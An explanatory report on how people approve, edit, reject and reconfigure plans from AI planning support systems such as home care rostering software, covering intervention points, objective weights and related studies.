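# Human final decisions in AI planning support systems: where people can intervene when parameters are set and when plans are used

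## What is an AI planning support system, and what does it mean for a person to decide last?

An AI planning support system is software that computes a plan for a person, who then decides whether it goes ahead. The plan may be a staff roster, a production schedule, a set of delivery routes or an order list. Each involves fitting many small decisions together, within limits of time, money and staff, before the work starts. *Assessing the Transparency and Explainability of AI Algorithms in Planning and Scheduling* (Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues, 2023) lists manufacturing, logistics, transport, healthcare and project management among the fields for such tools. "AI" here includes mathematical optimisation, which is decades old, as well as models that learn from past data and, more recently, language models.

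The planner is the person who works with the system, such as a ward manager, a dispatcher or a care coordinator, often with no training in how the software works. The planner usually decides last, with the power to approve, change or reject a plan before it takes effect. If this formal right makes no difference to outcomes, the planner has only nominal control.

### The parts of a planning system

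A home care service, for example, has to decide which carer visits which client, and in what order. Ceschia, Da Ros and colleagues (2025), in *A unified formulation for home healthcare routing and scheduling problems*, trace three decades of research on this problem. A service might have five carers and thirty clients, spread over a small town and the villages around it, and its coordinator needs a roster for tomorrow. Some clients need insulin before breakfast, while others want help with the shopping and do not mind when it comes. One carer is not qualified to dress wounds, another has to finish by three, and several clients are used to a particular carer.

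The system starts with data on addresses, travel times, the length of each visit and its permitted start times, and each carer's qualifications and shift. A model turns these data into a formal description of the choices open to the service and how they depend on each other. The description includes, for instance, the fact that a carer who finishes in one village at 9:40 cannot start in the next at 9:45.

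Hard constraints are limits that no proposed plan may break. A simpler version of the problem, which leaves out travel, appears in Kieu, Do and To (2026), in *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation*. Their model assigns only carers who are qualified and available, and then adds four limits:

- every requested service gets exactly one carer and one time slot;
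- no carer delivers two services at once;
- no patient receives two services at once;
- no carer's workload exceeds the regular allowance plus the permitted overtime.

Many rosters will satisfy all of that, and the objective function is the formula that scores how good each one is. Kieu and colleagues score three things: how many extra carers a patient sees across repeated visits of the same kind, how much overtime the plan uses, and how well each carer suits each service on a scale from 0 to 4. The last part of the description is the parameters, which include thresholds, default values and weights. The weights determine how much one goal counts against another. Setting all of these parameters is called parameterisation.

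The solver is the part of the software that searches for a plan. Thirty visits can be divided among five carers in more than 900 billion billion ways, even ignoring the order of the visits. Some solvers can prove that no other plan scores higher than the one they found. Kieu and colleagues tried two commercial solvers on 48 artificial test cases, and the solvers either found a best allocation or proved that no valid one existed, typically in under a second. Other solvers stop at a good plan. Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues (2025) see little need for a perfect plan, since a manager may change it anyway. In *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being*, they assign error-checking work in financial firms with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate plans and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones.

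"Best", then, means best by this formula, with these data and within these limits. *Nurse-patient relationship for multi-period home health care routing and scheduling problem* shows how much the formula can miss. In its example, two carers share six days of visits to one patient. If the score counts only the number of different carers, every way of dividing the days scores the same, including a roster in which one carer comes five days in a row. The paper argues that this roster should score higher because the carer and patient get to know each other.

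### An optimiser and a language model at work

The software company Visma sells *Route Planning*, a conventional optimiser for home care. According to its product page, the algorithm compares thousands of route variations, accounting for skills, travel distances, time windows and tasks that must follow one another. Customers can adjust the importance of each feature. A planning administrator then reviews the suggested routes, modifies them and puts them into effect.

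On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along waypoints planned by Anthropic's language model Claude, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude worked from overhead images, joined ten-metre segments into a path and revised its draft. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. They also edited the plan. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the changes as minor. In one, the rover drivers split the route more finely at a narrow corridor because ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of the sand ripples beside it.

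A language model can also translate a planner's requests for an ordinary solver. *APEX* (Grumbach and Görlitz, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-6-astra this way in production scheduling. The planner asks in plain words for a new rule, a different goal or a what-if run (a trial calculation with changed inputs or parameters), and a numerical search still produces the schedule. In 24 test sessions on a small invented factory, the language model made every requested change correctly. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) adds a safeguard to a similar design. The language model may propose changes to the description of the production system, but a person must approve them, so the person decides on that description as well as on the plan.

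### Forms of the last decision

Approval is the plainest form. The system shows one roster, and nothing goes out to the carers until the coordinator agrees to it.

Choosing among several plans gives the coordinator more to do. *Mathematical models and heuristics for the home health care routing and scheduling* (2023) recommends this approach for home care because it is difficult to weight conflicting goals in advance. The solver instead returns a set of plans, none of which can be improved on one goal without getting worse on another, and the coordinator picks one. A coordinator may find it easier to decide whether to save ten minutes of driving if it means an elderly client loses her usual carer than to set an abstract weight.

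Planners can also edit a plan. The software in *Tradeoff-Aware Territory Design* (2026) divides a company's customers among its sales staff and presents each result as a scenario, which people may adopt, adjust or use only as a reference. When the solver runs again, a term in the objective function protects deliberate human changes from being undone. Without something like this, planners might have to make the same correction after every run. Finally, a planner can reject the plan and either ask for another or plan by hand. The system in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) gives an operator all three options (accept, revise or cancel) after a simulation of the production system has tested the proposal.

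An override is any change to a proposed plan or rejection of one. Most overrides are interventions, which affect one case or period and leave the system working as before. For example, the coordinator might swap two of tomorrow's visits. A reconfiguration is a lasting change to how the system makes plans, such as when she has the weight on continuity permanently raised.

Some plans take effect unless someone objects. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, lists ten levels of automation. A system that gives a person limited time to veto a plan is one level higher than a system that acts only if the person approves. If a coordinator is too busy to open tomorrow's roster, an approval rule holds it up until they respond, while a veto rule lets it take effect without a response.

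This is roughly the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) describe a system with a human in the loop as one that takes no action until someone approves it. This suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors its status and can give it guidance, which suits work that moves too fast for approval at every step. The European Commission's ethics guidelines use the terms differently. As summarised in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, they define "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and extend "on the loop" to involvement in the design. An organisation that promises "a human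 in the loop" may therefore mean that a person approves every plan, or only that a person could step in.

### Why a plan is harder to judge than a single case

Much of the discussion of human oversight concerns single cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), uses examples such as reading a mammogram or estimating whether a suspect will reoffend. In such cases, the reviewer looks at one person or one image, and later events often show whether the judgement was right.

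A roster has no single correct answer to be checked against. Many rosters would be acceptable, and which one scores best depends on an earlier choice about what matters. Kieu and colleagues compared a weighted score with a rule that puts continuity strictly first, then overtime, then the match between carer and service. The continuity-first rule gave better continuity and less overtime in 42 of 48 artificial cases, but a poorer match in all 48. Neither set of allocations was wrong. The coordinator cannot find out later which roster was best either, because she will see only how the chosen one went.

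The parts of a plan also depend on one another. Suppose the coordinator gives Mrs Berg the carer she likes for her nine o'clock visit. That carer now reaches the next client late, a later visit falls outside its time window, and someone else must take it over. A roster can therefore work badly even when each line looks sensible, and the other visits may depend on a line that looks odd. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) notes that coordinators who change schedules by hand at the last minute may not know how the change affects the rest of the schedule.

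### The case for deciding last, and the case against

The most practical reason for having people decide last is that the planning model leaves things out. Ceschia and colleagues found that a widely used formulation of the home-care problem omitted carers' shifts, their different starting points, and incompatibilities between particular carers and patients. Their own fuller version still plans only one day at a time. In log transport, *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues, 2026) describes planners who regularly adjust computed plans to follow rules that nobody has written into the software. The data can also be out of date: Grumbach and Görlitz cite a factory whose planning system took in new data once a day while conditions changed by the hour, and whose staff repeatedly overrode its plans.

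This reason is strong only where the planner knows something missing from the model, and it can weaken over time. Abdellaoui and colleagues trained predictors on plans that a Canadian forestry company had carried out, then built the predictions into the solver so that planners had less to correct by hand. The method can capture recurring habits, but it can't account for a road that closed this morning, which a planner may still know about from a phone call.

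More data cannot remove a conflict between values. Duckworth and colleagues weigh the completion of urgent tasks against the well-being of the analysts who do them, including whether each gets a fair share of the rewarding work. Somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, but they can do so before the system produces a plan, when they set the goals and weights. A coordinator with ten minutes to approve a roster may not be able to reconsider that choice properly.

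Organisations also want someone to answer for the plan. A named person gives staff and clients somebody to complain to, but the EDPS warns against using that person to deflect accountability for what the system does. An organisation would be doing this if it held a coordinator responsible for a roster she had neither the time nor the authority to change. Letting a person decide last may also make staff more willing to accept the system. The FAA guidance cites studies in which users preferred to be in control of a system, and people who feel that a plan has been imposed on them may work around it. Staff acceptance affects whether a system gets used, but it is little evidence that the plans improve.

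However, people may make a good plan worse. Planners usually edit one part at a time, under time pressure and without seeing the whole plan. Abdellaoui and colleagues warn that such edits can introduce inefficiencies and make quality vary between planners. The EDPS states more generally that adding a person to a decision system does not in itself improve outcomes.

Two opposite tendencies make the problem worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than people. Hobbs and Li explain that the first can give way to the second because people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust when it makes a mistake. In a study they cite of an automatic system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, one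 pilot expected that pilots would switch it off after a single error.

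## At which points can a person intervene, from set-up to execution?

When a home care coordinator opens tomorrow's roster, other people have already made most of the decisions behind it. Someone chose the data and the model months or years ago, and someone else activated the goals and limits. How much she can still influence depends on which of these choices she has the right to reopen.

Four roles share the rights to intervene. The supplier builds and sells the software, and the administrator configures it for the organisation. The planner, here the coordinator, uses the software every day. The manager is responsible for the service and decides who may change what. In a small service one person may fill several roles, and contracts differ, so the third column of the table gives only the usual arrangement.

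| Point | What a person can change | Who usually holds the right | How long the effect lasts | What is out of reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model | Which records the system uses; which choices and goals it can represent | Supplier, with the manager who buys the system | Until a new version | Goals and facts that the model has no place for |
| Goals and hard constraints | Which goals count; which limits no plan may break | Manager decides, administrator enters them | Until someone changes the configuration | Plans beyond a limit, which the solver never offers |
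| Weights, thresholds and defaults | How much each goal counts; values such as travel-time allowances | Supplier sets the starting values, administrator adjusts them | Every run until someone changes them | The order in which a run ranks plans |
| Inputs for one run | Staff on duty, visits, locked appointments | Planner | One run | Nothing, if there is time for another run |
| What-if runs | Any input or parameter open to the user | Administrator, sometimes planner | None until someone applies the result | Nothing |
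| Choice among alternatives | Which of the proposed plans to use | Planner | One plan | Plans that the solver did not return |
| Editing | Single visits, carers and times | Planner | One plan; a new run may undo it | Nothing until release |
| Approval or rejection | Whether the plan takes effect | Planner, sometimes manager | One plan | Promises to clients and staff, once the plan is out |
| Replanning during execution | Work that has not started | Planner | The rest of the day | Completed visits |
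| Reconfiguration afterwards | Anything in the first three rows | Administrator or supplier, with the manager's consent | All later plans | Plans already carried out |

### Choices that come before any plan

Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, argues that people make choices at many stages of decision support before any user sees a recommendation. Someone first decides whether a task should have algorithmic support at all. Analysts then pick the data sources, the period (the last three months, say, or the last ten years) and the areas to include. They decide whether holidays count and which records to drop as outliers. After that they choose a method, its settings and how to display the output. According to Meyer, analysts often leave these choices implicit and don't necessarily work out how each one affects the result.

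Suppose the supplier of the home care system estimates the length of a visit from past records. A client has had nine visits of 30 minutes and one of two hours, on a day when she had fallen. The average is 39 minutes across all ten visits, or 30 if an analyst drops the long one as an outlier. Either figure is defensible, but if the analyst drops the long visit, the coordinator sees only "30 minutes" in the roster, with no sign that a visit was left out.

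Meyer's evidence comes from studies in which many research teams analysed the same data. In one, 29 groups examined whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. The groups used 21 different combinations of background variables, and about two-thirds found a significant effect. These teams were testing a hypothesis, whereas a supplier building a planning system can check predicted visit lengths against real ones. The studies therefore can't show how often such choices change a roster, but they make it hard to maintain that the data alone determine the output.

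Meyer's main subject is machine learning, though he acknowledges that older, rule-based systems also depended on many human decisions. In an optimiser, the largest early choice is the model. Liu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop*, separate defining a model from using it. Usually, an expert modeller studies the problem and simplifies it into a general mathematical form. Users then set the parameters for their own case, refine the goals and limits, run the solver and work on the results.

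Liu and colleagues recommend letting users add their own constraints, but a solver built for linear formulas cannot accept a non-linear rule, and people without training in optimisation may not understand an abstract constraint. Jayarathne, Mishra and colleagues (2025) write that earlier interactive tools that allow varied kinds of feedback also require expertise, because users have to alter the optimisation model by hand. A coordinator who is allowed to change the model may therefore still need the supplier to do it.

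### Goals, limits and default values

Suppliers decide which goals a customer can set. Microsoft sells a scheduling optimiser for mobile workers such as repair technicians, and its *What's New for Dynamics 365 Resource Scheduling Optimization v3.0 Release* announces a new goal, the use of preferred staff. In home care, this would come close to sending clients their usual carer. Customers with earlier versions presumably could not rank this goal, even if their managers valued continuity.

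The organisation sets its priorities by ranking the aims that the supplier's software offers. Microsoft's *Resource Scheduling Optimization overview* gives examples such as short travel, full working hours and high-priority appointments. Microsoft's *Define optimization goals* rules out travel time as the first aim, because the software could achieve zero minutes of travel by scheduling nothing.

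Whether a rule is entered as a hard constraint or a goal also greatly affects which plans the coordinator sees later. According to Timefold's *Constraints*, part of a routing product's manual, the software ranks a plan that breaks no hard constraint above one that does, even if the first is a million points worse on everything else. If the administrator enters "finish by three" as a hard constraint, the coordinator will never see the roster in which a carer stays until ten past three and four clients keep their usual visitor, even though the carer might have agreed to it. If the rule were entered as a goal with a penalty, that roster would remain a candidate.

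Default values that nobody has changed also affect the plan. In Timefold's product, every active soft constraint, meaning a goal that a plan may miss but loses points for missing, normally starts with a weight of 1. The goal of sending highly rated technicians starts at 0 and has no effect until someone raises it. Timefold's *Configuration overrides* includes a correction for travel times, which multiplies the time from the map by one number and adds a fixed allowance for things like parking. By default, the multiplier is 1 and the allowance is zero. A service that chose 1.1 and five minutes would turn a ten-minute trip into a sixteen-minute one. For a carer with six such trips, this adds 36 minutes of travel time a day. If the longer times are realistic but the service has kept the defaults, she will run late every day, and the coordinator may well blame her or the roster.

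The right to change such values often belongs to the administrator. Microsoft's *Resource Scheduling Optimization configuration* describes separate security profiles for administrators and dispatchers, who are the planners here. The default ranking of goals is an administrative setting, but users can choose a different one when they start a run. ServiceNow's *Schedule Optimization components* also describes role-based access for administering and running the optimisation. Both sources are suppliers' descriptions of what their products allow. They don't show how organisations assign these rights in practice or whether dispatchers use them.

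### From the evening run to the last visit

At five in the afternoon, the coordinator enters the facts that apply only to tomorrow. One carer will be on a course, and a new client is coming home from hospital. Mrs Berg's daughter will be there at nine to meet the carer, so this visit must not change. Microsoft's product has a "Do Not Move" setting that keeps the assigned worker and the estimated arrival time while the solver rearranges the other visits.

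Before settling on a roster, a coordinator might use a what-if run to check whether half an hour of overtime for one carer would let three clients keep their usual visitor, without changing the real roster. Microsoft describes these simulations as a feature for administrators, who can apply the result, discard it or try other parameters, though one way to start a simulation is from the schedule board where dispatchers see their appointments. A coordinator without that permission has to ask someone else, and may not do so at five in the afternoon. Some trials happen much earlier. Staff at a Belgian home care organisation made extensive pilot runs with a planning system that Maya Duque helped to develop, while the organisation was still introducing it with a software company.

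The coordinator can compare rosters if the software offers several, or edit the roster if it offers only one. What happens to her edits depends on the design. Liu and colleagues recommend letting users lock the parts of a plan they like, so that the solver changes only the rest. They built such a tool for delivery routes and tried it with ten participants, who found it highly usable. This is encouraging about the interface, but solving set problems is different from planning a roster while the phone is ringing.

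Other systems combine editing plans with setting weights. In interactive optimisation, as *LAPPI* (2025) describes it, the planner reacts to a plan, the system revises the weights or constraints, and the solver runs again. *LAPPI* adds a language model to help turn preferences into a formal problem. Interactive optimisation gives the planner influence over settings that an administrator would otherwise control. It also raises the question of whether the revised weights still apply the next evening or the system goes back to the old ones.

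The next point is approval, if the system requires it before a plan takes effect. Microsoft's optimiser can start at a fixed hour, on an event such as a cancellation, or on command. Microsoft describes review before release as something simulation mode adds, which suggests that ordinary runs take effect without it. Dispatchers then see the result on the board and handle the exceptions. A coordinator who works this way can still change the roster, but carers may already have it on their phones by the time she sees it.

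At ten past seven the next morning, a carer calls in sick. INFORMS's *O.R. Improves Quality and Efficiency in Home Health Care* mentions sickness and cancelled or added visits among the last-minute changes that make daily planning difficult. The City of Stockholm has used a planning system called Laps Care in a number of units since 2003. The coordinator can run the solver again for visits that have not started. She can't change the insulin visit that another carer has just finished, and she would be reluctant to move clients who have already heard when to expect someone. As the day goes on, there are fewer visits she can rearrange. An administrator could have corrected a mistake in a travel-time default in a minute last month, but dealing with its effects now takes her a morning of phone calls.

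### Herrmann's six levels of intervention

The table orders the points by time. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) instead orders interventions by the mental effort they take. It has one scale for continuous control, such as driving, and one for decisions about separate cases, such as a warehouse system that decides when to reorder goods. The second scale fits planning better. This report adds the home care examples below.

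| Level | What the user does | Herrmann's warehouse example | In the home care roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects or delays a decision | Delay one order until a storm has passed | Hold back one new visit until the hospital confirms the discharge |
| 2 | Modifies the outcome for the current case | Enter data on special requirements in an emergency | Give one visit to another carer |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the current case | Enter a rule that certain goods no longer have priority | Allow one client's visit to start an hour later tomorrow |
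| 4 | Changes parameters or rules to explore the effect | Avoid a route to see whether transport gets faster at rush hour | Try the roster with half an hour of overtime |
| 5 | Changes rules for certain types of future case | Delay some types of order until a supplier updates its warranties | Send two carers to all heavy-lifting visits until a new hoist arrives |
| 6 | Handles several dependent cases, with their side effects | Hold one order until a court ruling, although other deliveries depend on it | Move a morning visit and follow its effects through the whole day |

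A person may move up through several levels of intervention while dealing with a single problem. Herrmann's example is a plant operator who receives a warning that a pump is about to fail. She can ignore the warning (level 1) or raise the limit for tolerable pressure fluctuations (level 3). She can also check past cases in which the warning was right to see whether the system would still have given it under the higher limit (level 4), which teaches her about the system as well as the pump.

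Herrmann orders the levels using action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan, monitor their actions and use feedback. The more planning and anticipation an intervention requires, the higher its level. He derived the levels by analysis and did not test them. He thinks testing would be hard because nobody has yet built a complete interface for such interventions, and the problems that call for them are rare and difficult to stage in a laboratory. The boundaries between levels are somewhat loose. His warehouse example for level 2 has the user entering data, which sounds more like level 3.

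Small edits to a roster often belong higher on this scale than they seem to, because the visits depend on one another. Giving one visit to another carer looks like a level 2 change, but it can have level 6 consequences. If the software makes it easy to swap two names but doesn't show the effects, the coordinator has to anticipate them without help.

### Why an intervention differs from a stop and from a reconfiguration

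Herrmann places intervention between two pairs of extremes, the first being shutting a system down and letting it run. He describes truck drivers whose automatic brake assistant reacts when a car joins the motorway close in front of them. Some drivers switch the assistant off to avoid the unwanted braking, then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time while the system stays active in the background. The assistant would then resume and signal that it had done so.

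Another drawback of an emergency stop is that people avoid pressing the button if restarting is slow and costly. They let a bad process continue or find unofficial ways around it. The equivalent for the coordinator would be to throw out the computed roster and plan all 30 visits by hand. If that is her only alternative to accepting the roster, she will probably accept many rosters she has doubts about. She can act on a doubt more easily if she can hold back two visits while the other 28 go ahead.

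The second pair is interventions that leave the system's later behaviour unchanged and interventions that change it permanently. Herrmann explains this with an office coffee machine. A knob adds water to one cup, and the next person still gets the usual strength. If the knob altered every later cup, turning it would be a reconfiguration. The difference matters most where several people share a system, because each needs to know how it is currently set. If a weekend coordinator doesn't know that her colleague raised the weight on continuity on Friday, she may not understand why travel times have gone up on Saturday.

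The two can look almost identical in software. Timefold lets a user set the same weight either in the data for a single run, where it affects one roster, or in a saved profile, where it affects every roster that uses the profile.

Herrmann argues that when almost everyone adds water to their coffee, it is time to think about changing the preset amount. Repeating an intervention takes effort each time, works only if someone remembers to do it, and leaves the cause in place. Suppose the coordinator gives Mrs Berg back her usual carer every evening. The service could record that carer as preferred for Mrs Berg, or raise the weight on continuity for everyone. Raising the weight is a much broader change that would affect clients who have never complained and might lengthen the routes.

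Repetition is a reason to look into a change, but it doesn't prove the planner is right. She may be correcting a flaw in the model, or following a habit that made sense under an earlier contract. Herrmann therefore has managers evaluate whether interventions were reasonable, which requires a record of them. He would let the system suggest a reconfiguration, and let users make small adjustments or pass larger ones to technical staff, but he would leave the final decision about whether and how to reconfigure the system to people.

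Some systems need to be reconfigured even when nobody has intervened. Meyer cites Google Flu Trends, which estimated seasonal flu from people's search terms. It did quite well at first but later greatly overestimated the number of cases. Similarly, visit lengths can drift as clients grow frailer, and a coordinator who sees one day at a time will find it hard to notice.

### How much control is left at the end

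The person who approves last may therefore hold little of the total control over a plan. Meyer makes a related point with the ResQu (responsibility quantification) model, which measures what proportion of the reduction in uncertainty about an outcome is due to the person. Where automation classifies cases better than the person does, the model predicts that the person's share falls rapidly. Rostering is not a classification task, so the model's figures don't apply to the coordinator, but its logic partly does. If she would approve almost any roster the solver produced, her approval explains very little about which roster the carers receive.

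The person making the final decision may still take the blame, as the EDPS warns in discussing deflected accountability. Meyer borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, after the part of a car that absorbs a collision. Even when the system works well, she can be blamed for not checking if she follows it and it fails, or for interfering if she overrides it and something goes wrong.

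Military research has reached a similar view of control as something spread over many people and stages. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, write about defence systems, where an operator may have too little time to step in or may lose contact altogether. Control then has to come earlier, through limits on where, when and how the system operates. They list six things that determine how much control a person has:

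- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
- the ability to change what the system does;
- enough time to do so;
- an understanding of the situation;
- an understanding of the system;
- the ability to predict how the system will behave.

Our coordinator probably does well on the fourth because she knows the clients. She does badly on most of the others because she has only ten minutes, one roster and no access to the weights.

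Even a small share of control can matter when the person approving the roster has information the system lacks, for instance that a client will not open the door to a stranger. But the right to approve each day's roster gives that person no authority over the service's general priorities.

Managers can change who can intervene, and where, by moving rights as well as by adding them. Herrmann makes management responsible for the rules on who may intervene and under which conditions, and warns that many employees will only dare to reject a system's result if the organisation backs them. Of two coordinators with the same approval button, one may also be able to lock visits, try other settings and get a bad travel-time allowance corrected within the week, while the other can only accept the roster or start again by hand.

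## What does setting the parameters decide, and what can it not decide?

An administrator who sets the weight on continuity never picks a roster, but that number can determine which one the coordinator sees. Suppose four valid rosters exist for tomorrow. They differ in the carers' total travel time and in how many clients get someone other than their usual carer (a change of carer). The solver returns the roster with the lowest cost:

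cost = travel hours + *w* × changes of carer

Here *w* is the weight on continuity. The table gives each roster's cost at four values of *w*, with the lowest in bold.

| Roster | Travel hours | Changes of carer | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 | *w* = 1.6 | *w* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | **16.0** | 18.4 | 29.2 | 31.6 |
| B | 13 | 7 | 16.5 | **17.9** | **24.2** | 25.6 |
| C | 18 | 4 | 20.0 | 20.8 | 24.4 | **25.2** |
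| D | 16 | 6 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 25.6 | 26.8 |

A and B cost the same when 10 + 12*w* = 13 + 7*w*, which gives *w* = 0.6. B and C cost the same when 13 + 7*w* = 18 + 4*w*, which gives *w* of about 1.67. The solver therefore returns A when *w* is below 0.6, B when it is between 0.6 and about 1.67, and C when it is higher.

Raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.7 adds three hours to the carers' total travel time and lets five more clients keep their usual carer. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.6 changes nothing. The effect depends on whether the new value crosses a break-even point, and the administrator can't find these points without running the solver. They also change from day to day because the visits differ.

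### A roster that no weight selects

D never has the lowest cost, because its cost is lower than B's only if *w* is above 3 and lower than C's only if *w* is below 1. Yet no other roster beats it on both travel and changes, since B has less travel but more changes, and C the reverse. A manager could have a good reason to want D if, for example, the office has time to phone six clients to warn them that someone new is coming, but not seven.

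The weight makes each avoided change of carer worth a fixed number of hours. Moving from B to D avoids one change and adds three hours. Moving from D to C avoids two more changes and adds only two hours. If the weight is high enough to justify the first move, it more than justifies the second, so the solver chooses C.

A hard constraint of at most six changes rules out A and B. If the solver then minimises travel alone, it returns D, with 16 hours of travel. If the administrator adds the limit but keeps the old weight, the result still depends on *w*, and the solver returns D when *w* is below 1 and C when it is above 1. Tightening the limit to five gives C, and a limit of three leaves no valid roster.

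Some products ask customers to rank their goals instead of weighting them. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) sets out the difference formally. A weighted score lets a gain on one goal make up for a loss on another. With ranked goals, the solver first does as well as possible on the top goal, and then gives up none of that result for gains on lower goals. Ranking continuity first therefore selects C, and would still do so if C needed 80 hours of travel. Ranking travel first selects A. Neither order selects B, which many managers would probably consider the sensible compromise.

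A coordinator who sees only roster B on her screen can check that it covers every visit. She can't tell that a slightly lower weight would have saved three hours of driving, or that roster D would have spared one more client a visit from a stranger, so when she approves B, she also approves a trade-off she may never have seen.

### Why a weight is not the same as importance

In this example, *w* is measured in hours of travel per change of carer. At *w* = 1, the service will accept up to one extra hour of travel to avoid one change. If the software measured travel in minutes, the same priority would need a weight of 60. With the weight left at 1, A would total 612 and B 787, and A would rank ahead of B until the weight reached 36. So starting most goals at a weight of 1, as Timefold's product does, doesn't make them equally important.

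Some systems rescale each goal by the range of values it takes. Among the four rosters, travel runs from 10 to 18 hours and the number of changes from 4 to 12. Both ranges are 8, so equal weights on the rescaled goals amount to *w* = 1, and B comes out best. If a fifth roster is added with 34 hours of travel and 3 changes, which nobody would want, the ranges become 24 and 9. Equal weights then amount to *w* = 2.67, and the solver returns C, although nobody's priorities have changed.

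Working out the weight from people's choices may be easier than asking them for a number. A manager who prefers B to A and B to C has revealed a weight between 0.6 and 1.67. But if she prefers D to both B and C, no weight fits, because preferring D to B implies a weight above 3 and preferring D to C implies one below 1. Her choices are still rational, since she may have a threshold in mind, such as the six phone calls, which a weighted sum can't express.

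Weighted sums can still describe people's preferences reasonably well. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) derives weights for allocating donor hearts from community members' survey answers. Years of life gained per donor received the largest weight, 0.37, while transport efficiency and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients received 0.1 or less. Language models with access to the participants' written explanations predicted their answers no better than the weighted sum did.

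That study averages participants' weights to get the final weights, and it describes averaging as only one way to combine them. Averaging can produce a plan that is nobody's first choice. If half of a service's managers want *w* = 0.3, which gives roster A, and the other half want 2.5, which gives roster C, the average of 1.4 gives roster B. Roster B might be a fair compromise, but somebody should choose it knowingly.

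### What sensitivity analysis adds

Sensitivity analysis varies an input or parameter and records when the best plan changes. Roster B, for example, stays best for any *w* between 0.6 and about 1.67. If the administrator has set *w* to 1, B leads all three other rosters by the equivalent of two hours. At 1.6, B is still best, but C is only 0.2 hours (12 minutes) behind. A coordinator who knows the gap is this small can choose between B and C based on what she knows about tomorrow's clients.

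The same analysis can test the data. If real journeys take 10% longer than the software assumes, the break-even points move to 0.66 and 1.83. A service with a weight of 0.62 would get B with the old travel times and A with the corrected ones, even though its priorities had not changed.

The administrator cannot get D by varying the weight, however finely, but can get it by varying the limit on changes. With travel as the only remaining goal, a limit of 12 gives A, 7 to 11 gives B, 6 gives D, and 4 or 5 gives C. Using a limit also makes the choice between B and D concrete, because the administrator has to decide whether sparing one more client a change to someone new is worth three hours of driving.

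Neither kind of analysis can reveal a goal that is missing from the formula. If the score leaves out how tired the carers are, changing *w* will not add it to the score.

### When people can change the weights themselves

If a fixed formula misses things the planner cares about, one remedy is to let the planner adjust it. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned drone missions with an algorithm's help. The instructions encouraged them to maximise the total value of the targets and minimise mission time. Some versions of the interface also let them change the weights on five factors: target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and time.

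The best plans, measured by target value and time, came from an interface in which participants could not change the weights. Forest and colleagues thought people had probably chosen plans for other reasons as well. Participants later confirmed that they had decided for themselves how much risk to accept and had considered more than the two stated goals. They also gave their highest ratings to the interface that gave them the most control.

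The participants' lower scores don't prove that their plans were worse. The score was incomplete if avoiding risk had real value, but if only the two stated goals mattered, the participants did harm the plans. Six people are too few to settle much, but the measurement problem is general. Once a solver has found the best roster for the official weights, no roster the coordinator produces with different weights can score higher under the official formula. A service that judges her changes by that formula will conclude that they made the roster worse or made no difference.

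Clare and colleagues then ran their own experiment under time pressure. Each of 30 participants supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles, one of them armed. The vehicles searched an area for ten hidden targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones when the rules allowed it. An automated planner proposed schedules, which the participant could accept, reject or modify. Each participant did two 20-minute missions, one with fixed priorities and one with new priorities every five minutes.

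Participants worked with one of three versions of the software. The first had a fixed objective function. The second let them select one of five goals at a time: covering the area, carrying out search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The third let them select any combination. A selected goal had a weight of 1.0, and an unselected one normally had 0.05. The researchers allowed only this on/off choice because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

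Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the three groups. The differences lay elsewhere:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | People who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than the one-goal group, and corrected the status of unknown targets more accurately than the fixed group |
| Self-rated performance and confidence | Highest with combinations |
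| Satisfaction with the plans | No significant difference |
| Workload | No significant difference in busy time or self-ratings; some faster replies to messages with adjustable goals |
| Changes to the goals in 20 minutes | 28.3 on average with one goal at a time, 12.4 with combinations |
| Early search, when finding targets was the top priority | The one-goal group found the most targets |
| Breaking the rules on destroying targets | Three people, all in the one-goal group |

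For the one-goal group, concentrating the planner on a single goal helped while that goal was the right one. But it also meant constantly switching between goals, which Clare and colleagues think probably made errors more likely. They don't know whether inexperience or poor training also contributed.

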